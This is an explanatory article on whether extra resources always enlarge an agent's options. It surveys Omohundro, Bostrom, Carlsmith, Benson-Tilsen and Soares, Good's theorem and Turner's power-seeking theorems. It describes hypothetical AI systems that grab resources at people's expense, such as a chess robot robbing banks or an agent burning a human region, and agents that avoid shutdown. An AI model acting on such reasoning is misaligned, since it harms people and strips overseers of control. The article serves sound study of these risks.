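# Whether more compute and resources always enlarge an agent's options, and what follows for arguments about power-seeking AI

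## The claim and its place in the argument about power-seeking AI

Many arguments that advanced AI systems would seek power start from the claim that extra resources can only add to what an agent is able to do. A resource is anything an agent can hold and use to act, such as money, energy, matter, network access, or compute (computing power, the number of operations an agent can run). If the claim is right, agents with very different goals all have a reason to gather resources, and an AI system might gather them at people's expense whatever its goal. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how much of this follows.

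### Two travellers and three questions

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, describe two people heading to an airport by bus. One has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down, and the other does not. An *option* is a course of action an agent can take, and two courses of action count as the same option if they produce the same outcomes, or the same odds of outcomes. Both travellers have the option of riding the bus and missing the flight if it breaks down, but only the one with taxi money has the option of riding the bus and switching to a taxi if it breaks down. A traveller's *option set* is all the options open to her.

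The traveller with money can also leave it in her wallet all day, and her trip then goes just as it would have without it. The general assumption that an agent can leave a resource unused without any disadvantage or side effect is called *free disposal*. Banknotes nearly meet this assumption, but the same sum in a sack of coins does not, because she has to carry the sack and guard it.

The claim that resources add to what an agent can do conflates three questions. Let A be the option set without the extra resource and B the option set with it.

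- *Is the option set weakly larger?* B is weakly larger than A if it contains everything in A. Under free disposal it always does, because the agent can get back any option in A by leaving the resource alone.
- *Is the option set strictly larger?* B is strictly larger if it also contains something that A lacks. A voucher for a taxi firm that has gone out of business leaves the traveller with exactly the options she had.
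- *Is the agent's goal better served?* It is if the best option in B beats the best option in A by the agent's own standards. When the bus never breaks down and the traveller cares only about catching her flight, taxi money gives her a new way to travel and no better result.

Weak enlargement guarantees only that a resource does no harm to an agent that always picks its best option. It doesn't give the agent a reason to acquire the resource. The agent has that reason only if the resource would help it achieve its goal better. An argument about AI systems in general needs this to hold for most of the goals that such systems might have.

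### Goals and expected utility

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to get something else. The traveller wants taxi money to catch her flight, and she probably wants to catch the flight to see someone at the other end. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a wiki entry on a mirror of the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of plane passengers, who all have tickets because they wanted to be somewhere and expected the ticket to get them there, not because they have an independent urge to buy tickets. In the same way, an agent can go after resources without valuing them for their own sake.

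*Expected utility* is the usual way to score options whose results are uncertain. Give each possible outcome a number for how much the agent values it, multiply each number by the probability of that outcome, and add up the results. Suppose the traveller assigns 1 to catching her flight and 0 to missing it, the bus breaks down one day in ten, and a taxi always arrives in time. Without money her best option scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. With money it scores 1, so the money is worth 0.1 to her. If the bus breaks down one day in a thousand, the same money is worth 0.001. In symbols, her goal is better served when

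$$\max_{b \in B} EU(b) > \max_{a \in A} EU(a).$$

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works in this framework. He treats each option as a lottery, a probability distribution over final outcomes, and assumes that the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. This assumption constrains how the agent chooses but lets it rank the outcomes in any way. Tarsney still calls it substantive.

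### Omohundro's chess robot

The argument about AI and resources owes its current form to *The Basic AI Drives*, a short conference paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008). Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He held that all computation and physical action need space, time, matter and free energy, and wrote that "almost any goal can be better accomplished by having more of these resources" (quoted on GreaterWrong).

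Omohundro laid out the steps most compactly in a talk on the paper, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. If the system can modify itself, it has a reason to remove inconsistencies in its preferences, because they waste resources. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and end up no better off. Omohundro concluded that such systems would move towards maximising expected utility and, since more resources serve almost all goals, would seek more of them. Tarsney assumes expected utility maximisation for his own results, but is sceptical of the argument that the threat of sure losses would force advanced agents to maximise expected utility.

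*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes Omohundro's running example, a robot that wants only to win chess games. The robot needs compute to run its algorithms and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it forms the subgoals of getting both. With nothing else in its goal to stop it, it would break into computers and rob banks. It would also rather have resources early, since it can then use them for longer and keep others from taking them first.

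These statements are about whether more resources serve the agent's goal better, and they don't mention option sets. They also vary in strength. The 2013 post says that more resources "usually" bring better outcomes, and supports this with the chess example and an appeal to what most goals require, but gives no proof. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states that if your goal is to play good chess and more resources help you play better chess, then you should try to get more resources. This is hard to dispute, but it assumes the contested point, that more resources help with the goal, and doesn't establish how many goals this is true of.

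### Bostrom's thesis and its two halves

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named and formulated the *instrumental convergence thesis* in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). The thesis makes two claims. The first is that attaining certain things would raise the chances of an agent's goal being realised, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom presents the second as a consequence of the first, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls the two claims Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, and he is one of several philosophers who think the first does not by itself establish the second.

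Bostrom argues that a superintelligence (a system whose reasoning far exceeds any human's) would have reason to acquire more resources than it needs to run itself, even with no society to compete in. People accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, such as status and influence, but he gives two reasons that don't depend on society. First, with mature technology, matter and free energy can serve almost any goal, because they can be turned into faster or longer-running computation, backup systems, or defences. Second, getting more would become easier. Once an agent can build self-replicating space probes, the one-off effort of a single successful launch could bring it a large part of the observable universe, which makes expansion worthwhile even if each extra unit of resource adds very little.

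He argues that this holds even for goals that look modest. An agent that cares only about its home planet could use resources from elsewhere to compute better ways to use the planet and to protect it. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could, after making them, repeatedly check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check would gain it less than the one before, but it would continue as long as checking had no relevant downside and no other action had higher expected utility.

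Bostrom states several provisos like that one. Acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for agents that cannot easily obtain them or convert them into something useful, or for agents competing with others of similar power. An agent may also prefer to have less intelligence if it takes time, effort or storage, as the sea squirt larva does when it settles on a rock and digests part of its own brain. Bostrom's claim therefore covers a wide range of goals and situations, but not every agent in every situation, and it is strongest for a superintelligence without rivals.

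GreaterWrong adds that something can help most goals more than doing nothing would and still not be the best strategy. Buying a $20,000 plane ticket would get you to San Francisco, for example, but it is a bad plan if another seller charges $400. Even if a resource would be useful to have, an agent deciding whether to acquire it has to compare that plan with everything else it could do.

### Carlsmith's six steps

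None of this yet amounts to an argument for catastrophe. Critics of that argument now usually target the version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It sets out six claims about the period up to 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. The labels here are Thorstad's.

1. *Possibility.* It will become possible and financially feasible to build AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And their models of the world represent, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining and keeping power would bring about.
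2. *Incentives.* There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. *Alignment Difficulty.* It will be much harder to build such systems so that they would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they meet in use, than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. *Power-Seeking.* Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, collectively causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage.
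5. *Disempowerment.* Some of this power-seeking will scale to the point of permanently disempowering roughly all of humanity.
6. *Catastrophe.* This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each claim's probability is conditional on the earlier claims being true, so the probability that all six hold is the product of the six probabilities. Carlsmith put this probability at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

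Power-Seeking and Alignment Difficulty depend directly on the claim about options. As Thorstad reads the argument, the usual support for Power-Seeking is that power is valuable to agents with many different goals. The support for Alignment Difficulty is that it is hard to find a useful goal for which power would *not* be valuable. Carlsmith, quoted by Tarsney, calls power useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Possibility and Incentives concern technology and economics, and Catastrophe concerns value. Disempowerment depends on the claim only indirectly, because even if more power always helps, that does not determine how much power a system would seek or manage to take. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that controlling resources might help a system achieve some other objective, but note that it does not follow that every capable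 AI must seek power.

The meaning of "power" also changes during the argument. The sense closest to the claim about options is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, while Carlsmith's later steps concern power over humans. Levinstein and Rushing distinguish being well placed to reach one's own goal despite surprises, which the taxi money provides, from control over resources that matter to humanity. They expect any capable agent with goals to seek the first kind of power, but argue that whether it would also seek the second depends on its goals and abilities. For example, being President of the United States brings a great deal of control but is little use to someone who wants to play professional baseball. They estimate a 25% chance that an advanced system would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

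Defenders of the argument, including Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith, hold some version of the view that resources and power help with so many goals that capable agents will tend to seek them unless their makers prevent it. Tarsney finds some truth in this idea, but thinks that it may predict little about agents whose goals are unknown, except where they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

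Sceptics such as Thorstad agree that money and other forms of power are useful for many goals, but they deny that anyone has shown that AI agents would therefore pursue power, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity.

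## The case that extra resources never reduce an agent's options

The case starts from a short proof. As before, A is the option set without the extra resource and B the option set with it. Suppose that B contains everything in A. Call the best option in A, by the agent's own standards, a\*. Because a\* is also in B, the best option in B must be at least as good as a\*:

$$A \subseteq B \quad\Rightarrow\quad \max_{b \in B} EU(b) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in A} EU(a).$$

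The two sides differ only if B contains a new option that beats a\*. Otherwise the agent can keep choosing a\* and do exactly as well as before.

The proof assumes free disposal, which already makes the option set weakly larger. Given that assumption, it shows that the extra resource cannot make the agent less able to achieve its goal. It does not show that the agent becomes more able to achieve it, or that the option set is strictly larger, since the inequality also holds when A and B are identical.

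Sienicki and Sienicki give the same inequality for policies, which are rules for what a system does in each situation it meets. They require the environment, the goal and the history so far to be the same on both sides, and the old options to keep their value and bring no added burden. The traveller with the sack of coins fails the last requirement. She can still ride the bus, but she can no longer ride it unburdened, so B no longer contains A.

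### A model with regions and resources

To apply the proof, someone has to show that B contains A. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model in which B contains A. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, to express Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments mathematically.

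The model's universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in one of finitely many states. At each time step, the agent takes one action in every region, and that action and the region's current state determine the region's next state. The agent also has a pool of resources. It can allocate part of the pool to each region, and the amount allocated determines which actions it can take there. It can always do nothing, which requires no resources. Each region then returns some resources, which may be more or less than the agent put in.

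Resources here include any technology that lets the agent turn some resources into others. The model can also represent space travel by giving the agent no effective actions in a distant region until it has obtained and spent the resources needed to get there.

The pool at the next step is

$$R^{t+1} = \Big(R^t \setminus \bigcup_i R_i^t\Big) \;\cup\; \bigcup_i T_i^R(R_i^t, a_i^t, s_i^t).$$

R^t is the pool at step t, and R_i^t is the part the agent allocates to region i. The bracket is the part the agent leaves unallocated, all of which carries over to the next step. The last term is the total that the regions return after the agent takes action a_i^t in state s_i^t in each region i.

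A strategy is a full sequence of actions and allocations. It is feasible if the agent has the resources for each action when the time comes. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state, adds these values up, and picks a feasible strategy with the highest total. Only the final state counts, so the agent loses nothing by spending the early steps on gathering resources.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources are "never detrimental" because they can only lead to more freedom of action. This is true in their model because of the bracket in the formula. An agent that starts with one extra resource can leave it unallocated and follow any strategy it could have followed before, with the same allocations. At every later step, its pool then contains at least what it would have contained without the extra resource. The regions react to the agent's actions and not to the size of its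 pool, and the agent places no value on the pool itself, so the strategy leads to the same final state, with the same value, as before.

The conclusion that extra resources are "never detrimental" follows from the model's accounting rules, which include free disposal. It could fail under different rules. For example, a large pool might attract thieves who damage a region, or storing one resource might use up another. The agent might also object to holding the resource at all, as a monk with a vow of poverty would. The paper does not argue that real resources are free of such effects.

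### Cheap lunches and three theorems

Benson-Tilsen and Soares focus on what the agent does in a region it is *indifferent* to, where every possible state has the same value for it. Anything the agent does there is purely instrumental. They define a *null action* as an action that yields no new resources. A *cheap lunch* is a course of action within one region that returns everything the agent puts in at every step and also returns something new at some step. A cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with is a *free lunch*. A cheap lunch is compatible with a strategy if it uses only resources that the strategy does not need in other regions.

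They prove three theorems.

1. *Theorem 1.* Suppose the agent is indifferent to a region, and there is a cheap lunch there that is compatible with some optimal strategy. Then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region.
2. *Theorem 2* adds the condition that the new resources are useful. Suppose they make possible a strategy for the other regions that beats anything the agent could achieve without them. Then every optimal strategy takes new resources from the region.
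3. *Theorem 3* drops the assumption of indifference. Suppose that the best and worst states of the region differ in value by at most Δ for the agent. Then every optimal strategy still takes new resources from the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ.

The first proof starts with an optimal strategy that has only null actions in the region and replaces those actions with the cheap lunch. The cheap lunch returns whatever it uses, so the rest of the strategy still has the resources it needs. The agent doesn't care what happens to the region, so the total value is unchanged and the new strategy is also optimal. The second proof considers any strategy that takes nothing from the region. Such a strategy can do no better elsewhere than the best result achievable without the region's resources. By assumption the agent can beat that result, so the strategy isn't optimal. The third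 proof is the same, except that it subtracts the most the agent could lose by changing the region.

Theorems 1 and 2 correspond to the two halves of the inclusion proof. Extra resources never make the best result worse, so an optimal agent may take them. They improve the best result only when they add an option better than the previous best, and an optimal agent must take them only in that case.

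The paper's informal claims are stronger than its theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that the agent will take any action that increases its pool of resources unless its goal gives it a specific incentive not to. Theorem 1 doesn't support that, because an agent that does equally well either way may leave the resources where they are. They also argue that rational agents will tend to "seize all available resources". Theorems 2 and 3 guarantee only that the agent takes some new resource from the region, which could be a small part of what is there.

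Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the first two theorems but finds them unsurprising. He gives the example of grinding coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. He objects that the argument about AI is meant to cover a wide variety of agents, including ones that care about people, and a result about indifferent agents doesn't apply to those. Theorem 3 does cover agents that care, but only up to a limit, and it doesn't show how many agents fall below that limit. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. Still, the theorems make explicit the conditions under which "may take" becomes "must take".

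### The Bit Universe in numbers

The paper illustrates the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, in each region, the agent can burn one bit, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip one bit from 0 to 1 or back. The agent wants as many 1s as possible at the end, and it may weight some regions more than others.

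If a region *a* has four bits, all 0, and no other source of energy, the agent can turn at most two of them into 1s. Each flip takes a unit of energy, the agent must burn a bit to get each unit, and a burned bit can never become a 1. The agent can reach two by burning the first bit to flip the second, then burning the third to flip the fourth. This leaves the region as X1X1, where X marks a burned bit.

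We can now add a region *h*, also with four bits, that the agent is indifferent to. Burning a bit in *h* yields energy whether the bit is a 0 or a 1. The agent burns all four, uses the energy on *a*, and finishes with 1111 in *a* and XXXX in *h*. This raises its best result from two to four. The conditions of Theorem 2 hold, so every optimal strategy takes energy from *h*.

In the intermediate cases, some of the bits in *h* are already X, so fewer of them can still yield energy.

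| Burnable bits in *h* | Most 1s the agent can get in *a* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 |

The first burnable bit makes the option set strictly larger, because the agent can now turn 0000 into 1000 without burning anything in *a*. But this doesn't help with the agent's goal. If it uses the outside energy to flip one bit, then burns a second bit to flip a third, it has two 1s and a single 0. It has no energy to flip that 0, and if it burns the 0, there is nothing left to flip. The third burnable bit is useless for the same reason. Even in a world this simple, then, an agent can gain options from a resource and have no reason to want it.

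Plentiful energy elsewhere also changes the result. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss the physicist Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will simply leave humanity alone. They reply that abundance elsewhere doesn't show that an agent would spare the region where humans live. Suppose the agent is also indifferent to a third region, *g*, which has four burnable bits. The agent can now get all four 1s by burning *g* and never touching *h*. Theorem 2 no longer applies to *h*, because the agent can't improve on its best result without *h* by using it. Theorem 1 still applies, so there are also optimal strategies that burn *h*. For this goal, the agent no longer has a reason to strip *h*, but it has no reason to spare it either. The paper's result, that the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in *h*, assumes that *h* is the only region to which the agent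 is indifferent.

Theorem 3 covers an agent that does care about *h*. Suppose there is no *g*, all four bits in *h* start as 1s, and the agent values each 1 in *h* at w and each 1 in *a* at 1. If it leaves *h* alone, it gets 2 from *a* and 4w from *h*. If it burns all of *h*, it gets 4. It therefore burns *h* if w is below 0.5 and leaves it alone if w is above 0.5, which is the threshold that Theorem 3 gives.

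Benson-Tilsen and Soares nevertheless conclude that the agent never leaves *h* alone, whatever its values. The example with w above 0.5 is an exception, but only because the bits in *h* already happen to be set as the agent wants. If they start as 0s and w is 2, the agent burns all of *a* and uses the energy to turn *h* into 1111. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat *h* as the region where humans live, and argue that humans would probably dislike the result in either direction, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's.

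Thorstad answers that the weights presumably come from the agent's designers, who could give *h* a high weight, so that resources would flow into the human region instead of out of it. He adds, correctly, that the claims about human preferences go well beyond the theorems. But a high weight makes the agent want 1s in *h*, which helps the people there only if they want 1s too. The model provides no way to estimate how likely that is, because it includes no people or designers.

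### Free information

Decision theorists proved a result of the same kind much earlier. For an agent that maximises expected utility, making a free observation before choosing is never worse in expectation than choosing straight away. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, describes how the statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked in 1957 why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, Leonard Savage had published a proof in 1954, and Janina Hosiasson had given closely related arguments in 1931.

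The traveller example shows this if she chooses between bus and taxi at the start and the taxi fare lowers her utility by 0.2, with the other numbers unchanged. The bus then has an expected utility of 0.9 and the taxi 0.8, so without further information she takes the bus. With a free and reliable forecast of whether today's bus will break down, she can choose accordingly. Nine times in ten she takes the bus and gets 1, and one time in ten she takes the taxi and gets 0.8. Her expected utility is now 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, so the forecast is worth 0.08 to her.

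Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, puts the core of the proof in one comparison. An agent that chooses now gets the maximum of an average, because it must pick one act for all the possible answers. An agent that learns first gets the average of the maxima, because it can pick the best act for each answer. In symbols, with acts A_j and possible answers E_k,

$$\sum_k P(E_k)\,\max_j EU(A_j \mid E_k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k P(E_k)\,EU(A_j \mid E_k).$$

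The inequality holds because, for any given answer, the act that is best on average does no better than the best act for that answer. The two sides are equal when one act is at least as good as every other whatever the answer is. For instance, if a taxi cost the traveller more than 1, she would take the bus every day and the forecast would be worth nothing.

Tarsney points out that this is closely related to the inclusion proof. An agent that learns the answer can still do what it would have done without knowing it, by acting the same way whatever the answer is. Learning therefore keeps every old option and adds new ones in which the act depends on the answer. He argues similarly that, with some idealisation, an agent that stays alive can bring about whatever would have happened without it, by doing nothing.

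Good's theorem therefore needs its own version of free disposal: the agent must be able to ignore what it has learned and be no worse off for having learned it. Good stipulated that the cost of the observation is negligible, but the observation must also have no unwanted side effects. Schwarz gives the example, adapted from Bradley and Steele, of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She would enjoy the novel more, for its suspense. If she first reads a summary that reveals the villain, she can still choose the novel, but without the suspense she will prefer the biography, and she will be worse off than if she had chosen without reading the summary.

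His second example involves another agent, a reliable predictor who has already put money in one of two boxes. She put $1 in the black box if she expected you to look out of the window before choosing, and $2 in the white box if she expected you not to. You think each prediction equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box, which is worth $1 in expectation. If you do look, you become confident that she predicted it, so you take the black box, which is worth only $0.50 by your original estimate. This assumes causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their effects and so treats the boxes' contents as fixed. Looking takes no money or effort, but it changes what you believe the predictor did, and so which box you choose.

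Critics and defenders of the theorem disagree mostly about how to describe such cases. Schwarz counts them as counterexamples and calls the theorem's general conclusion false. One can also say that the information was never free, because learning it spoiled something or led to a worse choice. On that reading the theorem holds, but anyone applying it first has to show that the information is free in this demanding sense. Anyone who assumes free disposal of resources likewise has to show that the disposal is free in this sense.

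### What the proof needs

Free disposal requires that an agent can leave a resource unused and have everything it cares about turn out as if it had never had the resource. Upkeep can prevent this. Energy in the Bit Universe keeps forever without upkeep, but a data centre needs power, cooling and guards even when no one is using it. An agent that could give up the resource immediately, without losing anything else, would avoid this upkeep, so upkeep matters most when a resource is hard to get rid of.

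Extra resources can also reduce an agent's options because of how other agents respond to them. A fortune may attract thieves, lawsuits and rivals even if its owner never spends it. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, regions cannot react to the agent's pool of resources. They say the model handles other agents only if the agent has some general way of predicting how its actions will turn out in regions that contain other agents.

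The proof also assumes a perfect optimiser, because it compares the best option in A with the best option in B. A bounded agent, which has limited compute and may miss its best option, might make a worse choice from a long list than from a short one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that maximising expected utility exactly is intractable in any realistic environment, and that assuming an agent can do it comes close to assuming omniscience. They expect that a powerful approximate maximiser would strip the same regions of resources if it could work out how, but say that their model cannot show when a given bounded agent would start.

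Good's theorem similarly requires the agent to update its beliefs correctly later and then choose the best act. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves 1989) extends the result to agents whose new evidence is itself uncertain. But *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) shows that the result does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing decision theories for such agents. An agent with imprecise beliefs might, for example, put the chance of rain somewhere between 30% and 60% but at no exact figure.

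Finally, the proof compares having a resource with not having it, but an agent usually has to decide whether to acquire it. Acquiring it takes time and effort, and may close off other options. An agent that spends a year earning money ends up richer, but loses whatever else it could have done in that time. If its options afterwards don't include everything it could have done otherwise, the proof doesn't apply. Tarsney thinks that most if not all real choices involve trade-offs like this, and that one path will therefore rarely if ever keep open every option that another does.

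The theorems about cheap lunches deal with acquisition directly, but only where it leaves the agent with no lasting loss of resources. MIRI's *New paper*, a 2015 announcement of the work, includes the proviso that the resources must be useful enough to outweigh what the agent uses up in extracting them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which takes a lot of energy at first but returns it later. Their formal definition is stricter, since it requires the agent to get back everything it put in at every step. Solar panels meet it only if one step of the model lasts long enough for them to return all the energy used to build them.

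## The case that most goals favour having more options

The inclusion proof can't rank choices that involve trade-offs, as most real choices do. For example, if the traveller sold her bus pass for taxi money, she would be sure of reaching the airport today but have no way to get around tomorrow.

Counting goals would give a stronger argument. If far more goals favour the money than the pass, someone who knows nothing about the traveller's plans can still guess that she will sell. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved results of this kind in the mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards. Tarsney looked for similar results in the more general framework of decision theory.

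### Two rooms and a shutdown state

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes. Each has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A *policy* tells the agent which action to take in each state. The agent's goal is a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each state. The agent collects the reward of every state it visits, but a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ close to 1 is patient.

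Their running example has eight states:

- *Start.* From here the agent can go left, go right or shut down. It can never come back.
- *Left door, L1 and L2.* The door leads to L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 forever, but from L2 it has to return to L1.
- *Right door, R1 and R2.* The door leads to R1 and R2. The agent can stay in either of them forever or move between them.
- *Off.* The agent has shut down and stays that way.

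A *visit distribution* records how often the agent will visit each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}].$$

Here π is the policy, s is the state the agent starts from, and e_{s_t} is a list with a 1 for the state the agent is in at step t and a 0 for every other state. If γ is 0.5, an agent that is off makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits to Off and none to any other state. The value of a policy is the sum of the discounted visits to each state multiplied by that state's reward. Two policies with the same visit distribution have the same value whatever the goal, so visit distributions are the options in this model.

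An agent has one option in Off, two in L1 (stay, or alternate between L1 and L2), and three in R1 (stay, move to R2 for good, or alternate between R1 and R2). Alternating between R1 and R2 is never better than staying in whichever has the higher reward, so the theorems can omit it.

The paper defines the power of a state as how well an agent there can do, averaged over a distribution of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

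V\* is the highest value the agent can get from state s if its goal is R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over the state it is already in. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense doesn't have to involve control over people.

Suppose we draw each state's reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Off then has power 1/2, the average of a single draw. R1 has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws, because the agent can stay in the state with the higher reward. L1's power is between the two, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.59 when γ is 0.9. It is lower than R1's because the agent can visit L2 only every other step, even when L2 has the higher reward.

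### What "most goals" means

These figures depend on the distribution of goals. If we were certain that the agent valued only being off, Off would have the highest power. To get results that don't depend on one distribution, Turner and colleagues count *relabellings*, which keep a goal's list of rewards but assign them to different states.

An action x does at least as well as an action y "for most goals" if, whatever goal we start from, at least as many of its relabellings strictly favour x as strictly favour y. Relabellings that favour neither are not counted, so "most" can mean exactly half of those that favour one action. For example, a goal that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the others has eight relabellings. Going left is better in three of them, where the reward is at the left door, L1 or L2, and going right is better in another three, where it is at the right door, R1 or R2.

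In the paper's sense, a state s has more options than s′ if the visit distributions available at s contain a copy of those available at s′ with the states relabelled. For example, R1 has more options than L1 because swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns both options at L1 into options at R1. This condition is looser than set inclusion, since the options at s and s′ can lead to entirely different states.

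The paper proves that a state with more options, in this sense, has at least as much power for most distributions of goals. It also proves that if the options after going right contain a relabelled copy of the options after going left, and the agent has no other route to either set, then going right is at least as likely to be optimal for most goals.

The proof pairs up goals. If left is strictly better than right for some goal, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their right-hand counterparts produces a goal for which right is strictly better. The swap never turns two different goals into the same one, so the goals that favour left cannot outnumber those that favour right.

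Goals that give 0 to one state and 1 to all the others break the tie between the rooms, because two of them favour going right and only one favours going left. A 0 at the left door or L1 favours going right, and a 0 at the right door favours going left. A 0 at R1 or R2 does no harm, because the agent can settle in the other one, and a 0 at L2 does no harm because the agent can settle in L1.

### Why shutdown needs a patient agent

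Thorstad restates the result about actions to include shutdown, so that at any discount rate, going left does at least as well as shutting down for most goals. But the theorem's condition doesn't hold for shutdown. An agent that shuts down reaches its final state in one step, while an agent that goes left has to pass through a door first, so no relabelling can turn the shutdown option into one of the left-hand options.

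The conclusion also fails for the goal of avoiding a single state. Shutting down beats going left when the state to avoid is the left door or L1, and going left beats shutting down only when it is Off. The other five relabellings are ties, so the count is two to one in favour of shutdown at any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

Turner and colleagues prove their own result about shutdown for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, the limit as γ approaches 1. Passing through a door then doesn't lower the agent's average reward, and only the states it keeps visiting matter. If one set of long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of a separate set, then for most goals the agent is at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the other. As a corollary, the agent tends not to stay forever in any particular state if it could stay in others.

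In the example, we can again give a reward of 1 to a single state. Shutdown is best if that state is Off, going left is best if it is L1 or L2, and going right is best if it is R1 or R2. A reward at Start or at a door makes no long-run difference. Avoiding shutdown is therefore best for four of the five states where the reward matters in the long run.

The corollary restricts only where the agent ends up, so a robot might still pause in the middle of a room and then move on. But an agent can't move on from shutdown, so it can end up elsewhere only if it never shuts down. The paper gives the same analysis of Pac-Man, in which dying leads to a single "game over" screen and staying alive leads to thousands of possible final situations.

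This counting treats every state as a separate thing an agent might want, and Thorstad objects that adding worthless options to the shutdown side could reverse the result. The result also depends on the agent's patience, since under these theorems an agent that cares mainly about the next few steps has no general tendency to avoid being switched off.

### The trade-school detour

Agents do not necessarily head for whichever state has the most power. Turner at first took an early version of the theory to mean roughly that they do, but he corrected himself in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* after two other researchers, Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy, pointed out the problem. The correction uses an example that Shah suggested.

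You can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third. You can also attend college after trade school, so trade school keeps all three careers open. Suppose you care only about your career and would rather start it sooner, and each career is equally likely to be the best for you. Then college is the right first step two thirds of the time, because two of the three careers need it, and trade school is the right first step only one third of the time.

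Trade school still has more power. If each career's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best of three averages 3/4 and the best of two averages 2/3. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* proves the general point using a small environment with the same four figures, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats it.

The two measures disagree because power averages how much each goal gains, while the count of goals depends only on which choice is better for each goal. Someone suited to the third career may gain a great deal from trade school. Skipping trade school saves only a little time for someone suited to a college career, but there are twice as many such people.

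Trade school leads to every career that college does, so set inclusion nearly holds here. If trade school took no time, the two thirds of people suited to a college career would be indifferent between the two, and nobody would have a reason to avoid trade school. With even a small delay, those two thirds would prefer college.

Turner and colleagues avoid such detours by restricting their theorems to choices where each action leads to states that the agent can't reach by taking the other. They think such choices are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions, and shutdown is a clear case. Acquiring more compute often looks more like trade school, because an AI system that already has enough hardware for its task could get more and then do the same task later.

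The paper conjectures that patient optimal agents tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents, but it doesn't prove anything about accumulating resources. It also warns that its theorems don't prove that superintelligent systems would seek power, since most real tasks involve incomplete information and trained systems rarely behave optimally.

Another appendix gives an example of how much the assumption of optimal behaviour can matter. One state has an astronomically large number of actions, half leading to one final state and half to another. In a neighbouring state, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. An optimal agent has more power in the neighbouring state because it can choose among three outcomes instead of two. But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice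 it can reach only one outcome from there, compared with two from the first state.

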